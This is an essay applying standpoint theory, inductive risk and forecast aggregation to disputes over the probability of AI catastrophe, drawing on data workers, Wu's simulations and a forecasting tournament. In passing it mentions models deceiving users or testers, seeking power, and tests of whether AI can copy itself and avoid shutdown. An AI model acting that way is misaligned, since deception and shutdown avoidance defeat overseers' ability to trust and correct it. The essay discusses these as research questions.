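Elizabeth Anderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on feminist epistemology lists seven things that a complete standpoint theory must specify. The table shows how Marxists specified them for industrial workers. The last column gives an invented example for AI catastrophe.

| What to specify | Marxist claim about workers | Possible claim about AI catastrophe |
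|---|---|---|
| The social position | The working class under capitalism | Low-paid workers who label data and check outputs for AI companies |
| The scope of the advantage | Basic questions about society and history | How companies respond to warnings about their systems |
| The aspect of the position that gives it | Workers' oppression and their central role in production | Daily work on the systems, for firms that can easily replace them |
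| Why that aspect helps | Workers experience production directly and want to know whose interests it serves | They see faults, see what happens to people who report them, and own no shares |
| The kind of advantage | Understanding what lies beneath the surface of capitalism | Better predictions of whether a company will act on a warning |
| Over whom they have it | Capitalists | Outside forecasters, and perhaps executives |
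| How people reach the standpoint | By becoming conscious together of their role in the system | By comparing experiences and organising to change their conditions |

Data workers are a good candidate because they resemble what the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins called the "outsider within", someone who works inside an institution without belonging to the group that runs it. Such people often have to understand both their own group and the one in charge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Māori, who had to learn English to survive colonisation, while the colonists could manage without learning Māori. Similarly, a data worker has to learn how an AI company wants its model to respond, but the company's managers can do their jobs without knowing anything about the worker's life.

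The claim in the last column is plausible, but much narrower than a claim about p(doom). If the scope were "the probability that AI will kill everyone", several other entries would no longer make sense. Nobody has experienced human extinction, and data workers have no special interest in learning the truth about it, since executives and their children would die too.

### Which premises fall within the scope

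Standpoint theorists usually limit their claims to a group's own subordination. In *Standpoint Then and Now*, Tanesini explains why these claims probably do not extend beyond the social world. She describes a standpoint as a body of beliefs and skills that helps a group understand and improve its situation, and argues that groups' different interests are more likely to affect beliefs about society than beliefs about, say, chemistry.

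A defender could try to apply standpoint theory more widely by pointing out that many AI catastrophe scenarios end with humanity under the control of something more powerful. Colonised peoples have already lost control of their countries to better-armed strangers, and their descendants may notice sooner how dependence turns into domination. That could help a forecaster imagine how people might give up power gradually, without a war. But the colonists were humans with familiar motives such as greed, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what a trained model will do.

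It is more useful to take the argument for catastrophe apart and ask about each kind of premise separately.

The claim that marginalised groups know more is weakest for premises about how AI systems behave, although even here it is sometimes right. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) applies standpoint theory to AI development, but not to catastrophe. It describes automatic filters that disproportionately labelled posts in African American English as toxic, and others that failed to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. Developers often train such filters on labels chosen by majority vote, which can discard the judgement of the few annotators who understand what a post means. Those annotators have an advantage because whether a phrase is an insult depends on how people use it.

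Whether a model will deceive its testers or try to gain power does not depend on social meaning in this way, and growing up speaking African American English gives no special insight into it. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that differences of perspective can also improve work with objective answers, such as searching a model for biological security threats. For that work, the differences they have in mind include technical knowledge and an understanding of how attackers think, which people can have without being marginalised.

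The case of the radium dial painters bears on premises about company incentives. In the 1920s the United States Radium Corporation told the young working-class women who painted its luminous watch dials that the paint was harmless, while its chemists handled radium with tongs and behind lead screens. When the women fell ill, the company commissioned a study that found radium was the cause, then misled the state's labour department about the findings. The women compared their illnesses and came to suspect the paint well before the public did. The managers, who had the report, knew at least as much, but the women were better witnesses because they had no reason to hide what they knew. Low-paid AI workers might be valuable to forecasters for the same reason, even on subjects where executives know more.

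Táíwò's *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* recounts the institutional failure behind the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Residents reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water within a month after the city switched its water source in April 2014. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. It later produced a report that kept lead readings within federal limits by leaving out two contaminated samples. Residents found outside scientists with laboratories, distributed sampling kits to their neighbours and proved the report wrong.

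The residents knew early on that something was wrong with the water and that officials were dismissing their complaints, but they needed a laboratory to measure the lead in it. A forecaster could learn from them how an agency full of experts can resist good evidence for more than a year. Such resistance is a reason to doubt Carlsmith's expectation that early accidents would lead people to correct dangerous systems.

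But Flint is less informative about how often agencies fail. People who have lived through one serious failure may overestimate how often others happen, because successful regulation tends to go unnoticed. An official who has read a thousand inspection records might estimate the failure rate better than a Flint resident but understand much less about how it feels to report a danger and be ignored, and a forecast needs both kinds of knowledge.

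Marginalised groups have the strongest claim to know more about whose warnings people believe, since this is closely tied to subordination. *Those Who Know Better* (Jingyi Wu, 2023) discusses research by the legal scholar Meera Deo, whose main sample included almost a tenth of all women of colour who were law professors in the United States. Most of the women in the study had experienced silencing, harassment or similar treatment. One had counted more than ten times when her colleagues ignored her suggestion and then praised a man for repeating it. A forecaster who assumes that companies will hear about dangerous behaviour as soon as an employee notices it should ask people with this experience. Coxon's resignation post reached millions of readers, but if a data labeller noticed the same problem, her warning might go no further than her supervisor.

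The evidence from disaster recovery is more mixed. The evacuation of New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina in 2005 relied mainly on private cars, and tens of thousands of residents, many of them poor and Black, had none. Officials could look up the number of households without a car, but residents knew which neighbours needed a lift and who would refuse to leave a sick relative. Such knowledge would matter if an AI failure shut down hospitals or payment systems, but much less if AI systems had taken power permanently, because getting it back would require things nobody has had to do before.

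### How a group reaches a standpoint

Even where the scope is right, a group has to work out its standpoint together. Standpoint theorists call this requirement the achievement thesis. In *Thinking Outside-In*, Hundleby credits the name to the philosopher Sharon Crasnow, who was thinking of Haraway's warning that seeing from below is hard to learn.

The history of the term "sexual harassment" shows how this can work. A woman whose boss pestered her might have thought that she had an unpleasant boss, or that she was somehow at fault. Women had to compare their experiences to see a pattern and name it. Researchers could then count cases and courts could hear them, so other people could check what the women had learned. Hundleby adds that related work on rape led to the recognition that acquaintances commit it more often than strangers do.

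The achievement thesis is also the main answer to the charge of essentialism, which is that standpoint theorists treat all members of a group, such as women, as if they thought alike. Tanesini reports that Elizabeth Spelman and bell hooks argued that women have no single shared experience, because a woman cannot separate what happens to her as a woman from what happens to her as a Black or working-class person. Nancy Hartsock, one of the theory's founders, replied that she had described a feminist standpoint, not a womanly one. Tanesini thinks Hartsock partly invited the misunderstanding, because her early work drew on psychoanalysis to suggest that women have their own style of thinking.

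Later theorists accepted that there are many standpoints. Anderson reports the philosopher Alison Wylie's view that feminist epistemologists now largely agree that members of a group do not necessarily think alike and that no standpoint is automatically better than others. Hundleby cautions that experiencing one kind of oppression does not guarantee sensitivity to another. A forecaster who asked for "the view from the Global South" on AI would be making the mistake that Spelman and hooks criticised, because a software founder in Lagos and a farmer in Bangladesh may have very little in common.

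This answer makes the advantage harder to claim for AI catastrophe, because if a standpoint takes years of collective work, there may not yet be one on this subject. In 2023 more than 150 people whose work had supported Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and agreed to form a union. Their main concerns were pay, insecure jobs and the psychological harm of viewing violent material. By organising they could learn a good deal about how technology companies respond to complaints, which is relevant to some of the premises, but they would have no particular reason to investigate whether future models will seek power.

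A theorist can also use the achievement thesis to protect a theory from counterevidence. If a data worker says that her company takes warnings seriously, a theorist who disagrees can reply that she has not yet achieved the standpoint. To avoid this, the theorist should decide who has achieved the standpoint before hearing their estimates, perhaps by asking who has taken part in organising or investigating the company. Fazelpour and Fleisher similarly recommend that AI developers work with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups, because recruiting by demographic category alone can give developers false confidence that they have included the relevant knowledge.

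### Whether oppression itself gives the advantage

The philosopher Lidal Dror has asked what produces the advantage. Oppressed people may tend to have more relevant experiences and stronger reasons to think about them, in which case other people could catch up by listening and studying. Or being oppressed may provide knowledge that nobody else can have, even in principle. Dror accepts the first explanation and rejects the second except where a claim is partly about the experience itself, such as how humiliating a certain kind of treatment is. Dror concludes that privileged people often deserve blame for not understanding oppression, because they could have learned about it.

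*Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* (Walter and Mossner, 2026) defends the second explanation, arguing that some knowledge of how oppression works is emotional at root, so members of dominant groups cannot acquire it. Even if this is right, it would give marginalised people exclusive knowledge of oppression, not of AI catastrophe. A worker's anger at a dismissed complaint might alert her to something that her manager cannot feel. But she would still have to count the dismissed complaints to estimate how many there are, and her manager could count them too.

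Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) draws a practical conclusion from work by Dror and others. Social position is a rough proxy for the experiences, incentives and contact with other knowledgeable people that produce an advantage in knowledge. If an investigator of oppression knows only that one of two possible informants belongs to an oppressed group, she should ask that one first, but if she can find out what each has experienced, she should rely mainly on that.

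The same advice would work for forecasters. Suppose one woman from Nairobi has labelled data for five years and seen managers reject three safety complaints, while another works for a bank and has never dealt with an AI company. The first is better placed to estimate how companies treat warnings, although both have the same nationality and gender. A white man in Ohio with the same experience as the first woman might be nearly as well placed. Dror's account therefore supports asking people with relevant experience, many of whom will be marginalised because companies give this kind of work to marginalised people.

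### How being ignored can help a group learn

Wu simulated communities whose members learn from one another and found that a group can benefit when others ignore its evidence. This could explain the advantage without relying on the experience of oppression.

Wu's model can be illustrated with doctors choosing between an old drug that cures half of their patients and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. The new drug is better, but the doctors don't know this. Each doctor starts with a random credence that it is better, prescribes it if her credence is above 50%, and otherwise prescribes the old one. After every round, the doctors share their results and update their credences by Bayes' rule. Wu divides the doctors into a dominant group, whose members ignore the other group's results, and a marginalised group, whose members use everyone's results.

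Bad luck can mislead the doctors. Suppose they know that the new drug cures either 60% or 40% of patients. If a doctor is 70% confident that it cures 60%, and then sees it fail three times, her confidence will drop to 41% and she will go back to the old drug. She learns nothing about the new drug by prescribing the old one. If all her colleagues have seen the same failures and also given up, nobody will ever discover the mistake.

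The dominant doctors ignore the other group, so they miss some early failures, and some of them may keep testing the new drug for longer. The marginalised doctors might abandon it quickly, but they still see the dominant group's later successes and can change their minds. Wu ran the simulation 10,000 times for each combination of settings. The marginalised group reached the truth more often than the dominant group, and usually more often than a community in which everyone listened to each other. But the community as a whole reached it less often and more slowly than one in which everyone listened. Wu therefore does not recommend ignoring people, which she also considers unjust.

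In a variation where people mostly had contacts within their own group, marginalised members still reached the truth more often than dominant members, even when they had fewer sources of information, but they could lose their advantage in speed. In another variation, the dominant group gave the marginalised group's evidence less weight instead of ignoring it. Both groups then reached the truth equally often, but the marginalised group got there sooner.

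Wu's result depends on the marginalised group being able to see the dominant group's evidence. In a commentary on her work in the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman points out that her explanation does not apply to people who cannot see that evidence because discrimination has shut them out of education. It would not apply to data workers either if their employers kept safety test results from them. The doctors in Wu's model also get a result from every treatment, whereas nobody can learn the chance of extinction by repeated trials. The model is therefore much better suited to comparing safety techniques than to estimating p(doom).

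If an epistemic advantage comes from seeing other people's evidence while they don't see yours, even the most powerful people in the AI industry could have it. Wu notes that industry scientists who read published research but keep their own results secret occupy the same place in the network as her marginalised group. They learn better than the academics, who see only what other people publish. An AI company that studies all the public work on AI safety and withholds its own test results would benefit in the same way.

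### Who speaks for a group

Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but objects to a common way of applying them. He describes a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist, who offered to give him a story she was planning because he is Black and she is not. Neither had grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood the story was about. Táíwò is a philosophy professor whose parents entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled immigrants. The advantages that separated him from the people in the story also helped explain why Helen was talking to him and not to them.

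Táíwò calls it deference when people in an influential room hand authority to whoever there belongs to the relevant group, whatever that person knows. Education, immigration law and money have already determined who gets into the room, so the people there tend to differ systematically from those they supposedly represent. Deferring to them still seems respectful, and they may well know more than anyone else present. Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022), an interview with Táíwò, summarises his objection that deference gives too much power to elite members of oppressed groups and makes caricatures of marginalised people.

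An AI forecasting panel could easily make Helen's mistake. Suppose its organisers invite a Kenyan computer scientist with a doctorate from Stanford and treat her as the voice of data workers in Nairobi. She may have excellent judgement about AI, but unless she has studied those workers closely, the panel will learn almost nothing about how companies treat them just because she is Kenyan. Táíwò notes that the emergency manager who oversaw Flint's switch to a new water source was African American, like many of the people the water poisoned.

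Deference can also be unfair to the person who receives it. The computer scientist may want to discuss how models learn to deceive, but the other panellists keep asking her about wages in Nairobi. If they accept her answers without checking them, they can blame her if one turns out to be wrong. Táíwò argues that such deference lets people avoid their own responsibility. He would rather people sought out information and built institutions that connect them with those who are not yet in the room, as the residents of Flint did with their scientists.

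### The bias paradox

If everyone's view is partial, preferring one view to another is hard to justify. Feminist critics of science faced this problem when they objected to sexist bias and then proposed that feminist values should guide research, which seemed to replace one bias with another. Standpoint theorists face a version of the same problem. Longino and the political theorist Susan Hekman argued that these theorists cannot easily claim both that there is no neutral place from which to compare perspectives and that some perspectives are better than others.

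The philosopher Louise Antony argued in 1993 that bias is not always bad for knowledge. She drew on the idea that a child learning to speak hears only a limited sample of sentences, which fit many possible grammars. The child could not learn the language unless her mind already favoured some grammars over others. This bias is good because it leads her to the grammar that people around her use. Antony thought we should judge a bias by investigating whether it leads towards the truth, which we can do without being free of bias ourselves.

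For Anderson, values can help an investigator decide which questions matter and how to classify what she finds, but she has to judge which answers are true by the evidence. Tanesini explains that Anderson distinguishes a value-neutral theory from an impartial one. Someone may investigate how AI companies treat data workers' complaints because she wants to help the workers. Her inquiry is not value-neutral, but it can still be impartial as long as she reports what she finds, even if she finds that the companies acted on nine complaints out of ten.

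The philosopher Kristina Rolin gives a third answer, that the paradox arises only if people need a completely neutral starting point to compare views. In practice they rely on beliefs that none of them currently has reason to doubt, and they can question any of these later. An AI executive and a data worker who disagree about company safety might both accept a dated record of complaints and responses. The record has its own history and may leave things out, but it could still show that one of them was wrong.

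These answers work better for some premises in the argument for catastrophe than for others. If a person who habitually distrusts companies predicts which safety promises they will keep, others can check over time whether the distrust made her more accurate. A person biased towards expecting extinction cannot show in the same way that the bias leads to the truth. Antony's answer therefore gives a marginalised group a way to earn trust in its predictions about company behaviour, but no direct way to earn trust in its estimates of p(doom).

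### Insiders, academic critics and safety researchers

The same questions apply to everyone else in the dispute. Employees of AI companies are better placed to judge what unreleased models can do, because they work with them every day. They may also know how managers responded when somebody last raised a concern. But Tanesini points out that powerful people can have strong selfish reasons not to know certain things. An employee whose shares will gain or lose value with the next release has a reason not to look closely at whether it is safe. This would tend to lower her estimate of the danger, whereas critics of the industry usually suspect insiders of exaggerating it.

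After he resigned, Coxon had seen two companies from the inside and no longer depended on either for a salary, so he could speak more freely than his former colleagues. That resembles the double vision of Collins's outsider within, although she was writing about people whom society subordinates, which does not include well-paid AI researchers. His advantage is in what he saw at the companies, and it weakens as the subject moves towards what governments would do in a crisis.

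Academic critics such as Recht, Narayanan and Kapoor do not need an AI company's approval to keep their jobs, so they are well placed to question assumptions that company staff may take for granted. But they have interests too. Attention and research money spent on extinction risk may not go to the harms they study, and a scholar known as a sceptic would find it embarrassing to change her mind. Timnit Gebru, a Black woman who once helped to lead an AI ethics team at Google, fits Collins's description better than most participants in the debate. She does not base her argument on this background. If she did, it would support her claims about how companies treat internal critics more than any estimate of how likely AI is to kill everyone.

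Safety researchers have sometimes been in the position of Wu's marginalised group, since for years they read mainstream research while many academics dismissed their warnings. This might have helped them to anticipate how quickly AI would advance. But Wu's model assumes that the ignored group weighs all the evidence correctly, and many ignored groups do not. Safety researchers also depend on donors who take the danger seriously, which gives them a reason to keep finding it serious. Many of them now hold well-funded positions and advise governments, so they can claim the advantages of being outsiders less easily than they could ten years ago.

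## What wider participation would change

Every group in the dispute over AI catastrophe has some useful knowledge and some motive for getting things wrong, so a panel organiser might sensibly invite them all. The organiser would still have to decide what to ask them. One option is for experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe and for the public to decide what to do about it, though philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone can keep these two jobs separate. If they can be separated, the public can do its part without views about machine learning, and the experts need no special views about what matters.

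### How sure is sure enough

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner 1953) argues that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A drug maker should be very sure that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, while a manufacturer can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

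Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. The consequences of such an error affect how much evidence is enough. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science, not only when they choose what to study.

Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would follow, and whether they ever considered the question in that form. The novelist Pearl Buck published a partial answer in 1959, after interviewing Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. By her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million. Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI over the next decade is more than 30,000 times as high.

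If Compton did set that limit, he set it for everyone alive, and he could not have used physics to determine whether it was the right one. AI companies are in a similar position. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, object that the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would apply the companies' own risk thresholds. Rudner's argument doesn't settle who should define those thresholds. But if choosing a threshold is an ethical judgement, being skilled at training models doesn't give anyone a special claim to make it.

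### Whether reporting a probability avoids the problem

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide how to act. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and a mistake will do more harm in some than in others. Evidence that a batch of polio vaccine is safe might be strong enough for a vet but not for a doctor who treats children, so the scientist who tested the vaccine can't choose one threshold of evidence that suits both.

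Hubinger more or less followed Jeffrey's advice by giving a probability. A regulator, a parent and someone with a pension can each decide what 10% within a decade means for them. On Jeffrey's view, more people should take part in deciding how to act on the estimate, but not in making it.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability *p* has accepted another hypothesis, that its probability is *p*. This is unconvincing as a point about private belief, because Hubinger can be 10% confident of disaster without first accepting a theory about his own confidence.

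Publishing a figure is different, because it is an action with consequences. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so he had to choose which number to publish. He could reasonably have asked whether it would be worse to alarm his readers needlessly or to reassure them wrongly. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but she completes his reply to Jeffrey by distinguishing private from public decisions.

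Steele also considers the form in which scientists have to report their results, and the form of Hubinger's figure mattered. He wrote ">10%", which would be true whether his credence was 11% or 80%. If it was 12%, "under 20%" would have been equally true and much less alarming.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* and earlier work, Heather Douglas argues that the risk of error arises well before scientists reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists examined the same liver slides on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes regulators less likely to miss a danger, while counting them as healthy makes industry less likely to pay for a false alarm.

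People who test AI models also have to decide how to classify doubtful cases. Suppose testers read 1,000 transcripts and find 10 in which the model clearly deceived the user and 40 that are doubtful. The rate of deception is 1% if they treat the doubtful cases as honest mistakes and 5% if they treat them as deception. A forecaster who sees only the published rate may raise or lower her p(doom) because of the testers' value judgement, even if she reports a probability instead of a conclusion.

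Douglas argues, however, that values can affect how much evidence a scientist demands but cannot replace that evidence. A tester may count doubtful transcripts as deception because she thinks a missed deception would be worse than a false alarm, but she must not relabel a plainly honest transcript because a higher rate would help a campaign. By the same rule, Hubinger could not say 10% while believing 3%, even if he thought the larger figure would save lives.

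People who know nothing about machine learning could play a modest role in the estimate. A panel of citizens could tell the testers which way to err when classifying doubtful transcripts. Alternatively, the testers could publish the rates that result from erring each way and explain the difference.

Publishing both rates would be a form of hedging, which is how the philosopher Gregor Betz hopes to keep science free of value judgements. According to *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, Betz thinks the argument from inductive risk applies only to unhedged hypotheses. Scientists can add their uncertainties and assumptions to a claim until it is about as safe to assert as "coal burns". Hubinger, for instance, might have written, "If companies continue at today's pace and no government intervenes, my credence in human extinction by 2036 is somewhere between 2% and 40%."

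That would be much harder to get wrong, but also less useful. It would be enough for a government that would act at 1%, but would not help one that would act only at 10%. So the forecaster has to weigh the harm of misleading people against the harm of telling them too little, which is again a judgement about consequences.

Betz cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a body that hedges well. In reply, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still has to translate its claims. People changed Hubinger's statement as they repeated it, so a forecaster can't assume that others will keep the hedges when they translate a forecast. Hedging still helps because it makes a forecaster's choices easier to see and dispute.

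Rudner similarly thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, and he dismissed as "slightly juvenile" the picture of a passionless scientist who mirrors the world perfectly. Haraway attacked much the same picture thirty-five years later.

### When another forecaster improves the average

Inductive risk gives the public a reason to influence how experts make an estimate, even if doing so makes it no more accurate. Many advocates of wider participation also expect better accuracy. The social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that shows when this will happen:

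squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

The average squared error measures how wrong the forecasters are individually. The variance, which is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's mean, measures how much they differ.

Suppose three people forecast the noon temperature in a distant city as 20, 25 and 30 degrees, and it turns out to be 10. Their average is 25, which is 15 degrees too high, so its squared error is 225. Adding a fourth person's forecast of 2 degrees lowers the average to 19.25 and cuts the squared error to about 86. But if the temperature turns out to be 30 instead, adding that forecast raises the squared error from 25 to about 116.

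| True temperature | Forecasts | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20, 25, 30 | 241.7 | 16.7 | 225 |
| 10 | 2, 20, 25, 30 | 197.3 | 111.7 | 85.6 |
| 30 | 20, 25, 30 | 41.7 | 16.7 | 25 |
| 30 | 2, 20, 25, 30 | 227.3 | 111.7 | 115.6 |

The newcomer increases diversity in both cases, raising the variance by 95. When the true temperature is 30, her estimate is so far off that the average squared error rises by about 186, more than the extra diversity can offset.

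She doesn't have to be a good forecaster to help. Suppose she had said minus 15 when the true temperature was 10. She would have been off by 25 degrees, more than anybody else, but the average would have fallen to 15 and its squared error to 25. Her error helps because it is in the opposite direction from everyone else's.

Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the forecasters' mean squared error. Someone who knows nothing about the forecasters should therefore expect a smaller squared error from using their average than from picking one forecaster at random. This holds for forecasts of extinction as well as temperature. But it does not follow that inviting one more person will help.

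Suppose three forecasters put the chance of extinction at 1%, 5% and 30%, which average 12%. A fourth says 60%, and the average rises to 24%. The squared error of the average then rises from 0.014 to 0.058 if people survive, and falls from 0.77 to 0.58 if they die out. Nobody can know in advance which will happen, so an organiser who expects the fourth person to improve the estimate needs a reason to think the others are too low.

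The organiser of a forecast can't assume that people with different jobs will make different mistakes. When experts, superforecasters and the public forecast when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, their medians were similar, and all of them were too late, so averaging them would have cancelled very little of the error.

Fazelpour and Fleisher expect differences between people to be most useful for tasks that are complex or uncertain, or that require knowledge tied to a particular social position. For routine tasks, they think people's backgrounds may hardly matter. Forecasting AI catastrophe is certainly complex and uncertain.

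They also describe a benefit that comes before any forecasts are averaged. People in socially similar groups tend to assume that the others know what they know, so they leave important things unsaid, and they may keep their doubts to themselves to fit in. In a more mixed group, people expect disagreement and prepare for it. An AI researcher who has always assumed that companies will ignore safety warnings might have to explain why to a civil servant, and might find that her explanation is weaker than she thought. Her own forecast could then improve, whatever number the civil servant gives.

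Mixed groups also have drawbacks, such as friction and misunderstandings between people from different professions. Fazelpour and Fleisher think the benefits depend on members feeling able to speak up, which is less likely if a few of them control the others' funding or careers.

### Eight weeks of argument

If exchanging reasons improves forecasts, a long discussion might be expected to narrow disagreements about AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in the follow-up to its 2022 tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics worked together for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned participants.

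The sceptics and the concerned participants read background material and argued online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A future in which machines ruled over a comfortable human population would not have counted.

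The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussion did not cause all of even this small movement, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to greater attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they still disagreed. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen after the next few years. Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close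 about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

The two groups agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities in every relevant field, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

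Different general outlooks lay behind these disagreements. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived on their continents, and expected people to do badly against something more intelligent. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

The two groups, who had been more than a hundredfold apart on one question, were much closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population and very low well-being. The concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Whoever chooses the outcome and the deadline can therefore make a panel look divided or nearly united, which adds to the case for bringing outsiders in early.

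The collaboration is less informative about social position. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people for their opinions and expertise, and did not set out to compare the views of, say, data workers and executives. But they found that each group would learn a lot from seeing whether its own peers changed their minds. They think this is more likely because people expect peers they trust to have noticed new evidence, although deference alone could produce the same result.

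Some participants thought the disagreement need not affect policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". If officials accepted this, they could act before the two groups agreed on a probability.

### What the public thinks after hearing the arguments

The public could recommend how much risk to accept, the kind of threshold Rudner thought scientists were already choosing. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) asks what level of existential risk, if any, society should accept in order to develop advanced AI. The paper warns of "existential fatigue", in which overloaded people stop thinking about dangers that seem remote, and recommends deliberative polls as one remedy.

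In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group, give its members information and time for discussion, and then survey them again. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains, the result represents what the public would think if it had a better chance to consider the matter, not what it thinks now. Participants also choose among options that somebody else has drawn up. For example, a poll that offered only faster or slower AI development would give people who wanted public ownership of AI companies no way to express that view.

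Recent deliberations on AI have mostly dealt with subjects other than catastrophe. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 more from Colorado. The lab compared them with control groups of 273 and 67 people to separate the effect of deliberating from changes in opinion that would have happened anyway. The participants discussed algorithms that help make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing, not the risk of extinction.

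In Switzerland, 40 members of a citizens' assembly deliberated for four days and produced 20 proposals on AI. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, reports that 81% of respondents to a survey published with the proposals were concerned about malicious uses of AI and 77% about deepfakes. Only 10% trusted technology companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities and research institutes. An assembly drawn from people with these views might well object to companies setting their own risk thresholds, whatever its members thought about extinction risk.

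At a Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares argued that AI threatens extinction. The event measured changes in views on catastrophe, but it was much more limited than a deliberative poll. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience had another 13.

People raised their estimates of the risk and became more confident in them. Kestin and Soares report that average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. The increase was largest among those who had heard only a little about the subject before. They interpret the added confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. It could equally show how convincing one good speaker can be to newcomers who have not yet heard his best opponents.

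After the event, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more, though they had not done so before it. A public deliberation could therefore produce quite different estimates depending on who speaks and for how long. Its organisers would need to test this by giving different groups different speakers.

Opinions about priorities depended less on estimates of the risk. Even before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43% put the risk below 40%. At least 36% therefore held both views. After he spoke, the share who agreed rose only to 96%, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. Calling something a priority requires no sacrifice, however, and the audience might have divided sharply over a two-year ban on training larger models.

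Landemore and Tang propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to consider how fast the most advanced AI should develop. They compare the present race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may leave to chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. Companies and countries might likewise prefer a shared slowdown but keep racing because they don't trust one another. Landemore and Tang think a slowdown needs both verification and a witness whom all sides believe.

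A representative assembly could credibly report how much risk people are willing to accept, but it would still need someone to tell it how large the risk is. If it decided that no company should run more than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe, the concerned group in the 2023 collaboration would put the current risk far above that limit, while the sceptics would put it well below.

### One figure or a published spread

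Averaging those two groups' final medians gives about 10%, which happens to match the headline figure of September 2026, but neither group's median was close to that. An official who saw only the average could not tell whether the panel broadly agreed on 10% or was split into two camps with very different views of the future.

The official could learn much more from a summary of each camp's position:

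| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Median chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Median year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Typical starting point | More intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct | The world usually changes slowly |
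| What would be most informative | Results on whether people can align AI | The development of lethal technologies, and real cases of AI harmfully seeking power |

Tests of whether an AI system has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would inform both groups. A government that wanted to reduce the disagreement could start by paying for those tests, which it could not have identified from the 10% figure.

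Reducing a panel's answers to a single figure can also discard what only one member knows, as majority votes on hate speech can. In another of Fazelpour and Fleisher's examples, one person checking an AI system's output notices a privacy risk because she knows of other datasets that someone could combine with the output. If the checkers work separately and the majority decides, her answer looks like an outlier and nobody learns from it.

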